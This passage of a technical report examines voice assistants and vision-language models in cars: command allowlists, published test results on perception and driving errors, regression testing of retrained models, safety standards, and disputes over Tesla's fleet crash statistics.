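A safer design lets the language model interpret a request but leaves the decision to ordinary code. The model converts the driver's words into a short structured message, such as "reading light, off". The code looks up the message in a fixed list of permitted commands and checks the car's speed and the light outside before acting. Anything absent from the list has no effect. A cautious list might include these rules:

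| Request | Car parked | Car moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reading light or seat heater, on or off | Carry out | Carry out |
| Headlights on | Carry out | Carry out |
| Headlights off | Ask first if it is dark | Refuse |
| Defroster off | Carry out | Refuse if the windscreen may mist over |
| New destination | Carry out | Read it back, and ask first if driver assistance is following the route |
| Steering, braking or safety settings | Not on the list | Not on the list |

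The light check covers a car stopped in a traffic lane at night, which a rule based only on speed would miss even though other drivers still need to see the car. The list also treats "on" and "off" differently, because having no headlights when they are needed is dangerous, while having them on unnecessarily is only a nuisance.

Confirmation works only if the question states the consequence. "Turn off the headlights?" would have alerted the driver of the Z20, while "Are you sure?" might have drawn an automatic yes. Too many questions would distract drivers further and train them to agree without listening. Confirmation also gives little protection if anyone in the car can answer. Buick says Gemini can't distinguish the driver from a passenger, so a child in the back could approve a command the driver had not heard. For the most dangerous requests, refusing or requiring a physical button press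 is safer.

The unit that switches the headlights should hold its own copy of the rule and read the speed and light sensors itself. It would then reject an unsafe message even if the assistant, or someone who had broken into the infotainment system, sent it. General Motors owners receive Gemini through Google's Play Store, as The Next Web's *GM brings Google Gemini to four million vehicles* reports, so a later version of the app could accidentally remove a limit stored there.

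Carmakers can place a similar barrier in front of the driving computers, so that the cabin system can send them only a few kinds of message. In Waymo's driverless taxis, Gemini can adjust the air conditioning but works "entirely independently" of the driving system, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026). That separation would not have been enough in the Z20, where a person was steering and the command left the driver unable to see without touching any driving software. In a car with a human driver, the barrier also has to protect the lights, wipers, mirrors and anything else the driver relies on.

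In some cars, a voice assistant can already affect driving through navigation. Grok can change a Tesla's route while the car is moving, according to The Independent's *Tesla rolls out Grok AI assistant to UK and Europe*. If the driver is steering, a misheard destination at worst gives the driver wrong directions. But if FSD (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, is following the route, the car may take the wrong turn itself, although the driving software still decides when the turn is safe.

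Tesla also intends to let drivers direct its driving system by voice through Grok. In July 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied "Working on it" to an owner who wanted this feature, according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026). Musk had said in June that it was about three months away. In the article's examples, a driver asks the car to turn left at a stop sign or to park away from other vehicles.

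A fixed list can cover both requests if Grok translates them into a few defined manoeuvres, any of which the driving software can reject. The list can't cover every request, however, and a permitted manoeuvre can still be the wrong one. If the driver means the second left and Grok tells the driving software to take the first, the car may make a legal turn that the driver isn't expecting and has only a moment to stop. Tesla would need to test for such misunderstandings whenever the driving software or Grok changed.

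## Laboratory and track tests of vision-language models for driving

Carmakers have published few failure counts for the driving models they send to customers. Researchers have published more, mostly for general-purpose VLMs or VLMs with extra training on driving. None of the experiments below tested software from a customer's car, so their error rates don't apply directly to Li Auto's or XPeng's updates. But any maker of such a model should test for the kinds of mistake seen in these experiments.

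### Missed and invented objects

Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, proposed a test for a VLM to pass before a carmaker builds it into a vehicle. They took 1,000 daytime front-camera images of Boston from nuScenes, the collection of city scenes on which Li Auto's researchers tested DriveVLM. Each model had to list every car, bus, truck, bicycle, motorcycle, pedestrian and traffic light it saw on the road, repeating the word for each further object of the same kind. Two people labelled the images by hand, and a program compared the lists. The error rate for an image was

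$$\frac{|L \setminus G| + |G \setminus L|}{|G \cup L|}$$

Here $L$ is the model's list and $G$ is the human one. The numerator counts the objects the model wrongly listed plus those it missed, and the denominator counts every object on either list. If a street has three cars and a bicycle and the model lists three cars and a bus, it has made two errors among five objects, an error rate of 40%.

| | LLaVA (open model) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
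|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a fully correct list | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Average error rate | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Objects missed | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |
| Objects invented | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |

All three models are older than the leading ones of 2026, and a fully correct list is a strict standard, since a model that counts nine cars out of ten fails the image. The split between missed and invented objects is more useful, and all three models missed more than they invented. Missing an object may lead a car to hit a cyclist, while inventing one may make it brake for nothing, as Teslas did after the October 2021 update.

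Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5-preview in a car would have cut missed objects by a quarter but increased reports of objects that weren't there by almost two thirds. The average error rate would have fallen, so it would not have revealed this increase.

The test also excludes people on pavements, including a child about to step off the kerb. To keep the labels consistent, the researchers told both the models and the human labellers to ignore them. The images include no night scenes or bad weather.

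Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tried a check that needs no human labels and could in principle run in a car. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the later answers supported the first. The check accepted only 62 of the 1,000 answers. By the researchers' count, 57 of those were sound, but the check also rejected 633 sound answers, so a car that relied on it would discard most of the model's sound answers. The researchers evidently used a looser standard here than in the main test, where only 78 of LLaVA's lists were fully correct. Agreement between answers is also weak evidence that they are true, because a model can miss the same cyclist all five times.

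### Rare events

Collisions are too brief and too rare for a general VLM to recognise reliably. *VLM-AutoDrive* (Bhat, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could classify dashcam clips four to six seconds long as normal driving, a near-collision or a collision, using 66 clips of each kind. Neither NVILA nor Cosmos-Reason1, a 7-billion-weight NVIDIA model trained to reason about the physical world, recognised any of the collisions. Cosmos-Reason1 called almost every clip normal driving, and its overall accuracy was 35%, about what guessing would achieve.

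The researchers then trained the models on about 43,000 clips of normal driving, 9,000 of near-collisions and 1,000 of collisions. With those proportions, accuracy reached 57%, but the trained model still didn't recognise a single collision. Training optimises average performance, and never answering "collision" causes errors on at most 2% of the clips. When the researchers repeated each collision clip 15 times and each near-collision clip twice, accuracy rose to 76% and the model began to recognise collisions.

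In their best versions, Cosmos-Reason1 found 36 of the 66 collisions and NVILA found 46. These figures are rough because there were so few clips, and a score of 36 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 43% to 66%. Cosmos-Reason1 also wrongly reported a collision in about two of the 132 other clips. A car that divided its driving into five-second clips would produce 720 an hour, so at the same rate the model would report about 11 collisions an hour that never happened. The real number would probably be lower, because half of those 132 clips were near-collisions, which are easier to mistake for collisions than ordinary driving is.

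Accuracy rose from 41% when the model received one image a second to 66% at 15 images and 76% at 30, because some collisions are visible for less than half a second. An update that gives the model fewer images a second to save computing time on an older chip could therefore cause it to miss these collisions.

After extra training to classify clips, Cosmos-Reason1 also lost its original ability to write out its reasoning when asked. Bhat and colleagues restored the ability by adding examples with written reasons, but the finished model was right 63% of the time when it wrote its reasons first and 77% when it answered directly.

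Traffic rules also have rare cases, few of which appear in recordings of ordinary driving. *DriveQA*, the benchmark in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, covers signs, right of way and other rules, like a written driving exam. Leading models handled the basic rules well but had significant weaknesses beyond them. For example, a model could know the general rule for bus lanes and still misapply it to a part-time one.

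### Answers that do not come from the road

A model can also choose the right action without using the camera images. *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark from Li Auto, tested this by withholding inputs from VLMs. Average accuracy fell by 3.3% without images, by 4.1% without the language input and by 8.0% without either. The paper treats these losses as evidence that the models need both. But losses this small also mean that the models could get most of their correct answers without images, so a high score on such questions is poor evidence that a model used them.

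*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* reached a similar conclusion from tests of 12 VLMs on 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs. When images were poor or missing, the models often still gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or hints in the question. Unbalanced test sets hide this. If the correct action in most scenes is to stop or go straight, a model that guesses one of the two will score well.

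If a model takes its answer from the question, rewording the question can change the answer. For example, an engineer might show a model the bus-lane sign at 8:50 and ask "Is the kerb lane closed to cars?" and then "May I drive in the kerb lane?" A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, and at least one answer didn't come from the sign. The engineer can word each question in several ways to check that the answer stays the same, then repeat it with the sign covered, when the model should answer that it can't tell.

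Technical settings can have the same effect as wording. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested two models that predict how video scenes develop. The test used 506 pairs of videos, each with one physically possible video and one impossible one, for example because a solid object passed through a barrier. Each model had to pick the possible video under four settings that varied how much of the video it used. Excluding ties, 30% of the results depended on the setting.

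In *A Hierarchical Test Platform for Vision Language Model (VLM)-Integrated Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2025), Zhou, Cui and colleagues connected ChatGPT-4, running on remote servers, to a Lexus hybrid and tested it on a closed track and in a car park in Indiana. The model received a camera image, a list of detected objects, the car's position and speed, and the passenger's words. It then chose among prepared manoeuvres, such as following or overtaking, and set how sharply the car should accelerate and steer. Conventional software drove the car along paths the researchers had recorded beforehand so that they could repeat each trial exactly.

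On a clear day, with a slower vehicle ahead and a passenger who said "The traffic is too slow", the model chose to overtake. In snow, with the instruction "Drive safely", it stayed in its lane and used gentler controls. Both choices are sensible, but the researchers changed the weather and the passenger's words together, so nobody can tell which one the model reacted to. To find out, they would have needed to test each sentence in each kind of weather, including an impatient passenger on a snowy road.

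Zhou and colleagues report that most parts of their Lexus platform were 100% correct, but this refers to the software that passes messages to and from the model. The weakest part, speech recognition, was right 92% of the time. The researchers give no count of good and bad driving decisions.

Attackers can also mislead a driving model by altering objects in its cameras' view, such as road signs. Li and colleagues cover this risk in their survey.

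### A Corolla among traffic cones

The weaknesses described so far concern what a model reports or recommends. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let general-purpose models control a real car directly. They fitted a 2022 Toyota Corolla with an aftermarket driving computer and used cones to mark out a 127-metre course in an empty car park, with one left turn, two right turns and a finish area. A model could request camera images, set the steering, speed and duration of a movement, or stop the car. While the model computed its next command, the car kept moving until the current one ran out. A driver sat with a foot over the brake and ended an attempt when the car left the course or came too close to an obstacle.

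Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation and reviewed its mistakes after each failure.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Typical time to choose a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% of the course | 100% | Not needed | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

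GPT-6 Astra took 5 minutes and 22 seconds to complete a course that a person could drive in well under a minute. The result is still notable because the model had probably received little or no training in driving.

Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn. The models detected the cones but misjudged which side of a diagonal line the lane was on. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly treated a cone's colour as marking the left or right edge. Grok 4.6 drove into a gap between cones and concluded afterwards that the car was wider than it looked, although the instructions had warned of this.

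The models were also weak at judging distance. Earlier versions of the experiment required them to describe their intended path in metres, but the researchers dropped this because the models couldn't estimate distances from an image accurately enough. In the final version, the models gave steering as a percentage of the maximum, which they could compare with what the car then did. Even so, Claude Fable 5.1's third attempt ended when it chose a gentle 30% turn in a car whose tightest turns had a radius of about 16 metres.

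The models usually produced a correct explanation of a failure, but some then made the same mistake again. Before its third attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol output a plan to ignore the colours of the cones, but it stopped at the same place as before. A correct explanation therefore doesn't guarantee a change in driving, which is a problem for using a model's written reasons as safety evidence.

The ranking rests on a single conversation per model, so a repeat test could have produced a different order. The equipment also introduced errors. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol requested a speed of 1 metre per second, but the car briefly reached 2.8. The scores also depend on how far the car may stray from the centre line. Ramabadran and colleagues counted progress while the car was within 4 metres of the line. With a limit of 3 metres, GPT-6 Astra's first attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49%.

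### Late answers

Delay affected driving on the cone course even at walking pace. GPT-6 Astra's car typically moved about 4 metres between capturing an image and accepting a command based on it. Grok 4.6 once sent a command 17 seconds after its last image, by which time the car had rolled 7.4 metres. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided some of this movement by letting its commands expire and reasoning while the car stood still, but the Corolla could turn its wheels only once it was rolling, so each restart made the next bend harder.

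On a motorway the same delays would be hopeless. At 120 kilometres an hour a car covers 33.3 metres every second.

| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | XPeng's upper limit for VLA 2.0 | 2.7 m |
| 300 milliseconds | Li Auto's separate VLM of 2024 | 10 m |
| 4.9 seconds | GPT-6 Astra on the cone course | 163 m |
| 6 seconds | Average reply in the test by Mahawatta Dona and colleagues | 200 m |

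The difference between the first two rows may look harmless. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared meets a stationary obstacle. It needs 69.4 metres to stop once the brakes act, so with a delay of 80 milliseconds it needs 72.1 metres in all. If the obstacle is exactly that far away, a car with the faster model just stops. The speed at which a car with a slower model hits the obstacle is

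$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2\,b\,v\,\Delta t}$$

where $b$ is the braking rate, $v$ the original speed and $\Delta t$ the extra delay. For an extra 220 milliseconds the result is 10.8 metres per second, or 39 kilometres an hour. Li Auto's VLM only advised a faster driving model, so its delay would not have postponed emergency braking in this way. A VLA that drives the car has no such cover unless a separate system brakes for it.

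The model's response time is only part of the delay. In the Lexus experiment, the platform sent a request to ChatGPT-4 every three seconds. If a vehicle pulled out just after one request, it would not appear in the model's input until the next. By then, a car at 50 kilometres an hour would have travelled 42 metres, and the reply would still have to arrive. Zhou and colleagues report delays of under 20 milliseconds, but these are for the software that links the model to the car and exclude the time the model takes to answer.

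Average response times also hide the slowest answers. If a model answers ten times a second and one answer in 1,000 takes a second, the car goes that long without a new answer about every 100 seconds. Engineers therefore need to compare the old and new versions on their slowest answers as well as their typical ones. Safety checks also take time, and Li and colleagues point out that a correct decision can become useless if a check delays it too long.

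### How engineers compare a new version with the old

Retraining can affect any driving situation, so engineers have to compare the old and new versions across a wide range of situations. For example, they might check whether the new version still leaves enough room when it passes a parked van. They usually combine several methods, starting with the cheapest.

Testing with a **fixed set of scenarios** puts both versions through the same situations with the same pass marks, such as at least one metre of clearance from the van. The set should include every serious failure the maker has already found. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a method in which engineers identify the cause of a past failure and generate related scenes, for example with the van further out, the light lower or the car faster. After an update, they rerun all of them to see whether the fault persists, weakens or disappears.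 This guards against a version that has learned to handle the original scene but not similar ones.

Such a set has to stay the same for both versions. If engineers add 500 hard scenes between releases, they need to run the old version on those too, or the new one will seem worse than it is. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of testing methods, reports that keeping track of versions is also much harder than for ordinary software, because the test data include large sensor recordings and simulation logs that may change with the software.

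**Recorded drives** are easy to replay, so engineers can compare the two versions over very long distances. They give both versions the same camera images and look for moments where the planned paths differ. Most moments are uninformative. In the part of nuScenes researchers use for testing, about three quarters of the images only require the car to continue straight. This leaves a short list of disagreements for people to review. Because the recorded car never follows the new plan, a replay can't show whether a small difference beside the van would have grown into a large one.

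**Closed-loop simulation** does show this, because the simulated car follows the new plan. Engineers can also run the van scene hundreds of times with slightly different traffic. But as with Li Auto's simulator, a learned world model may have to invent what was behind the van.

On a test track, the brakes, tyres and delays are real, and a dummy can step out from behind a van without danger to anyone. But the number of runs is small. A car that passes 20 runs without a failure could still fail as often as about one time in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level. Track tests are therefore better for checking the simulator's physics than for measuring how often a model fails.

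Shadow mode exposes the new version to roads that no engineer thought to test. When the new version disagrees with the old one or with the driver, it is hard to know which was right. If the new model disagrees with the driver once every 10 kilometres and the cars cover 40,000 kilometres a day, engineers receive 4,000 disagreements a day, and in many of them the driver was careless or both choices were fine. The car also needs enough computing power to run a second model. A 2022 car whose chip is already at capacity may not have it, although compressed models most need testing on cars like this.

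### Why new failures need their own count

Suppose a maker tests an old and a new version on 10,000 scenes. The old version passes 94.0% of them and the new one 95.2%. The summary looks like a clear case for release, but the results by type of scene are less reassuring:

| Type of scene | Scenes | Failures, old version | Old failures fixed | New failures | Failures, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
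| Roadworks | 2,000 | 260 | 120 | 10 | 150 |
| Other vehicles cutting in | 3,000 | 180 | 60 | 15 | 135 |
| Junctions with traffic lights | 4,500 | 150 | 18 | 20 | 152 |
| Pedestrians stepping out from behind a vehicle | 500 | 10 | 2 | 35 | 43 |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 200 | 80 | 480 |

The new version fails more than four times as often when a pedestrian steps out. The average conceals this because it depends only on the difference between repairs and regressions:

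$$\text{change in pass rate} = \frac{\text{fixed} - \text{new failures}}{\text{scenes}} = \frac{200 - 80}{10{,}000} = 1.2\ \text{percentage points}$$

A version that corrects 120 scenes and introduces no new failures has the same net gain as one that corrects 500 but fails 380 that were previously handled correctly. Engineers can tell these apart only by comparing the versions scene by scene.

A change in the test program can look like a change in the model. In one comparison, Huo and colleagues kept the weights of V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, fixed and changed only how the test program scored its predictions. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1% even though the number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226, because more tests ended in a tie and the accuracy figure excludes ties. The model also passed 114 of the 506 tests under fewer settings than before, and only 100 under more.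 Engineers therefore have to test both versions of a model with the same program and record which program they used.

Some apparent regressions are due to chance. If engineers run the old version twice in a simulator with slightly varying traffic, perhaps 30 scenes will pass the first time and fail the second, so about 30 of the 80 new failures could be due to chance. Running each of the 80 scenes many times with both versions would show which regressions are real. The 35 pedestrian failures would be hard to attribute to chance, because they are concentrated in one-twentieth of the scenes.

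One way to decide whether to release the new version is to weigh failures by the harm they would do. A rule that forbids any regression would block almost every retrained model and leave cars with the 200 faults this version fixes. The new version has 33 more failures than the old one in pedestrian scenes and 153 fewer in all other scenes. If all the scenes are equally common on real roads and a pedestrian failure is five times as harmful as any other, the new version is slightly worse overall (33 × 5 = 165, against 153). If it is four times as harmful, the new version is slightly better. The decision therefore depends on a judgement about relative harm, which the pass rate doesn't measure.

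Weighing gains against new failures also treats people as interchangeable. In this example, the car's occupants get most of the benefit, through better driving at roadworks, while pedestrians, who never agreed to the update, face the added risk. A maker could reasonably decide that no gain elsewhere justifies new failures that endanger pedestrians.

Engineers can try to fix the problem by training the model further on the 35 scenes, but they then need to test it on many pedestrian scenes it has never seen. Passing the original 35 would show only that the model had learned them. Even if a model passes 500 independent scenes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

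### What the safety standards ask when software changes

Several industry standards cover parts of this problem. They are not laws in themselves, but authorities and customers may ask a maker for evidence that it follows them.

| Standard | What it asks when software changes | What it leaves open for a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Analyse what the change affects, and repeat the relevant safety work and tests | How to limit the analysis when every weight may have changed |
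| ISO 21448 | Look again for situations the function handles dangerously, and judge the remaining risk | How many scenes to repeat and how many new failures to accept |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Support the safety claim with evidence about the AI system's safety-related properties | Detailed methods for deep neural networks |
| ISO 24089 | Plan, check and deliver the update through a controlled process | Whether the new model drives safely |
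| UL 4600 | Revise the safety case and its evidence to match the changed product | Numerical pass marks, and driver-supervised systems such as Level 2 |

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. It fits Tesla's 2021 fault, in which two chips lost contact, better than the 35 pedestrian failures, because in that example the chip and the code work as intended but the model has learned the wrong response.

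ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, when a function isn't good enough for the situation or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Manufacturers must search for dangerous situations, including unknown ones, and keep watching for them after the sale. A new failure with pedestrians clearly falls under this standard. But as Mahawatta Dona and colleagues note, neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 gives much concrete guidance on how to verify functions that use VLMs.

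The newest of the five is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800. It concentrates on machine learning and describes properties of AI systems that a maker can use to argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains. It doesn't cover specific methods such as deep neural networks, which every driving model in these updates uses. It also excludes the development of AI that is not part of the vehicle, though ISO allows makers to use the document as a reference where no other guidance exists. A large teacher model in a data centre appears to be outside its scope, even if the student model in the car reproduces its mistakes. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

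ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023), is the only one of the five devoted to updates. It sets requirements for the organisation that prepares updates and for each update project, including how makers assemble and deploy the software. It does not cover the development of driving functions. A maker could therefore comply fully, safely install the right file on every car, and still send out the version that fails with pedestrians.

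UL 4600, from a US standards body, is built around the safety case. It requires measurable indicators that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold, and an independent assessment. A maker could use the number of new pedestrian failures as an indicator and set a limit before testing begins, which would make it harder to explain the failures away afterwards. But UL wrote the standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a maker of Level 2 software would be applying it by choice.

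## What fleet data can show about a new software version

Only customers' cars drive enough miles for a maker to measure how often a new version crashes. Tesla publishes crash figures for cars using FSD (Supervised), and safety researchers have disputed nearly every step of how it calculates them. Most of their objections would apply to any maker that judged an update by its fleet's crash record.

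### The dispute over Tesla's figures

On *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page for drivers, Tesla claims "7x fewer major and minor collisions" with the system on. Tesla calls a collision major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that works only once. It compares its cars with an estimated US average, which it calculates from the distance all American vehicles travel and the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed. A car can need a tow after a crash too mild to set off its airbags, so the average includes crashes that Tesla would not count as major for its own cars.

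For much of 2025, Tesla's executives claimed that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. The calculation compared crashes that deployed airbags in cars using Tesla's systems with human-driver crashes that required a tow truck. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid it for Reuters (2026) using airbag crashes for both groups, and the factor fell to about three. He said other flaws made even that figure unreliable. In November 2025, Tesla removed its simpler Autopilot system from the data and lowered the claim to seven times safer, but it kept the mismatched crash definitions. Tesla also showed its published figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to a second Reuters review reported in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026).

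Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Its published explanation, which predates the investigation, describes the towing data as the closest federal match to its major collisions. This argument is weak because, as Reuters found, the same federal data include crashes in which airbags deployed. Tesla also notes that many crashes are never reported to the police, which would make the US average look too safe. That point is fair, though it probably matters less for crashes serious enough to need a tow truck.

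In a letter dated 16 June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data, and why it let Tesla redact the details of crashes (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They requested answers by 6 July. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes but not the distance their cars drive, so it can't calculate a crash rate from the reports. The senators urged it to collect data on distance driven, number of cars, crash severity and road type. They didn't ask for distances by software version, which the agency would need to tell whether a particular update had made the cars more dangerous.

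### Sources of bias

Tesla can compare its own cars with each other, which gives better evidence than comparing them with the US average. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval, compares driving with FSD (Supervised) to manual driving in Teslas that have automatic emergency braking and other active safety features. It covers North American driving from January to October 2025.

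| Type of road | Share of distance, FSD | Share of distance, manual | Major collisions per 100 million km, FSD | Major collisions per 100 million km, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| Main through roads | 11% | 10% | 8.9 | 28.5 |
| Busier town streets | 22% | 33% | 23.8 | 47.2 |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 37.1 | 62.1 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 12.4 | 31.5 |

Over all roads, manually driven cars had 2.5 times as many major collisions per kilometre as cars using FSD. But drivers used FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarest. If the manually driven cars had covered the same mix of roads as the cars using FSD, with the same crash rate on each type of road, they would have had 2.0 times as many major collisions per kilometre.

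Drivers also choose when to use the system on any given road. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman points to reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which leaves the human to drive in difficult conditions. The crash rate could therefore be lower with the system on even if it made no difference to safety.

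Vehicle age matters most in the comparison with the US average. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, according to Reuters. In Tesla's dossier, early Teslas without active safety features had two to three times as many major collisions per kilometre as newer ones, both driven by humans. Their owners may also differ, but much of the factor of seven probably comes from having a newer car.

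The rule for attributing crashes can also shift collisions between the FSD and manual-driving counts. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active within the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Suppose FSD steers into a closed lane, the driver takes over, and the car hits a barrier eight seconds later. Tesla would count this as a collision in manual driving. Some crashes also destroy the equipment that would report them, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. Missing reports may affect both counts, so they distort the ratio less than they distort the number of severe crashes.

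Finally, the figures measure the car and its supervising driver together. If an update halves the system's dangerous errors but drivers pay less attention and miss three times as large a share of them, collisions rise by half. Alert drivers can also keep collisions from rising when a new version makes more dangerous errors.

Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated a factor of 1.8 from an earlier set of Tesla's figures by comparing the system on with the system off. Koopman didn't consider even that comparison sound, and concluded that a like-for-like one might or might not find FSD more dangerous. The dossier's larger and more detailed data make a benefit more plausible, but they still reflect drivers' choices about when to use the system.

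### What a record without crashes can establish

In June 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system since its approval in April "without any relevant incidents" (RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*). A record like this doesn't mean that the rate of incidents is zero. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the probability of seeing none in $n$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is therefore

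$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 24 million kilometres, the 95% upper limit is one incident per 8 million kilometres.

RDW did not define "relevant incident", and the term can't have covered every collision. Tesla's figures for almost the same period include three collisions in 23.6 million kilometres, all off the highway, according to Tesla North (2026). With three events, the upper limit on the collision rate is about $7.75/n$, or one collision per 3.0 million kilometres. Manually driven Teslas on the same mix of roads would have had about one per 2.8 million kilometres. The Dutch data therefore provide only narrow support for a lower collision rate with the system, although Tesla advertised 3.5 times fewer collisions.

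The claimed factor had risen to 5.2 by late July, based on 65 million kilometres in five countries (Alvarez, 2026, *Europe*), and was 4.1 by September (Hesse, 2026, *Tesla legt neue Sicherheitsdaten zu FSD in Europa vor*). The July figure depended on six collisions, and two more would have reduced it to about 4, so these changes don't show that the software got better and then worse. The July figure was still stronger evidence than the June one, because manual driving on the same mix of roads would have produced about 26 collisions.

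Deaths are much rarer. Statistics Netherlands counted 675 road deaths in 2024 over roughly 140 billion vehicle-kilometres, according to Vasquez in *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report*. That is one death per 207 million kilometres. At this rate, the chance of no deaths in 24 million kilometres is 89%. Even a system with ten times that death rate would have a 31% chance of causing none.

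Tesla would need about 620 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that the system was no deadlier than Dutch traffic overall. By September, its European customers were driving about a million kilometres a day with FSD. At that rate, covering the distance would take about 20 months. The true distance needed is longer, because some of the 675 Dutch traffic deaths used in this estimate involved no car.

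Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND made this argument influential in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles, or about 440 million kilometres, without a death to show that they matched the US fatality rate of the time. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would have needed more than 12 years to cover that distance. Showing a modest improvement on that rate would take billions of miles.

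### How updates restart the count

Customer fleets can now cover such distances. Tesla's owners have driven more than 10.5 billion kilometres with FSD, according to the dossier, but that total spans many versions of the software. If Tesla replaced its European version every 60 days, each would cover about 60 million kilometres at September's pace, a tenth of what the test for deaths requires.

A maker can add together the distances driven on different software versions only if it can argue that the versions are alike in the ways that affect crashes. It cannot assume this after retraining, because the data were supposed to test it.

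Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the amount of test driving needed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, combined road data with a cautious estimate of the system's safety made before the test. Evidence about the design or earlier versions can then reduce the distance required, but only if the maker can defend that starting estimate for the new version. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations far more often than real traffic does, then corrected the results for how rare those situations are. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, although any errors in the simulated traffic carry over into the results.

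Another approach is to count less severe crashes and choose the comparison more carefully. According to Reuters, the robotaxi company Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for road type and neighbourhood, and counts the same type of crash for both. Koopman cites Waymo's claim of 79% fewer airbag crashes. Waymo's taxis have no supervising driver who could prevent a crash or choose when to switch the system on, so their record is easier to interpret. But Waymo also updates its software, and a total for the whole fleet can still hide a worse version.

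Tesla's dossier covers a long enough period to compare collision rates before and after version 13, which arrived at the end of 2024. On busier town streets, the rate of major collisions with FSD was 43% lower in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, while the rate for manual driving hardly changed. The fall is too large to attribute to chance. Better software is a likely explanation, but the distance driven with FSD more than quadrupled in that time, so the drivers and their habits had changed as well.

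The switch from version 13 to version 14, around October 2025, is harder to judge. The dossier's data end that month and don't separate the versions, but they allow a comparison of October with the months before it:

| Major collisions with FSD per 100 million km | January to September 2025 | October 2025 | Number in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 7.0 | 9.4 | 26 |
| Main through roads | 10.1 | 2.1 | 1 |
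| Busier town streets | 25.0 | 17.4 | 18 |
| Local streets | 30.6 | 71.8 | 15 |
| All | 12.3 | 13.4 | 60 |

The overall rate rose by only 9%, but the rate on local streets more than doubled. Manual driving on local streets had no comparable rise, so the season is an unlikely explanation, but chance is still possible. A jump this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in any single category, but with eight categories (four types of road and two levels of severity), the chance of at least one such jump is about 5%. Minor collisions on local streets also fell by 11%, which makes a general deterioration less likely. Tesla could settle the question by publishing the collisions and distances for each version.

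The gap matters for Europe because the software approved there is version 14.2.2.5, according to Vasquez, while most of the North American crash record in the dossier comes from earlier versions.

### A staged release as an experiment

A staged release lets the maker compare cars that have the new version with cars that don't yet have it. The comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If volunteers get the update first, they may drive more carefully than other owners or seek out difficult roads to test the software. If the maker instead picks the first cars at random and compares them with the rest over the same weeks, differences in weather, traffic and owners should largely balance out.

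Engineers should also count every kilometre that both groups drive, including those with the system off. A new version may change which roads drivers trust the system on, and comparing only assisted kilometres would then confuse the software's effect with the effect of different roads. Counting all kilometres avoids this problem but makes the software's effect harder to detect, because manual driving dilutes it.

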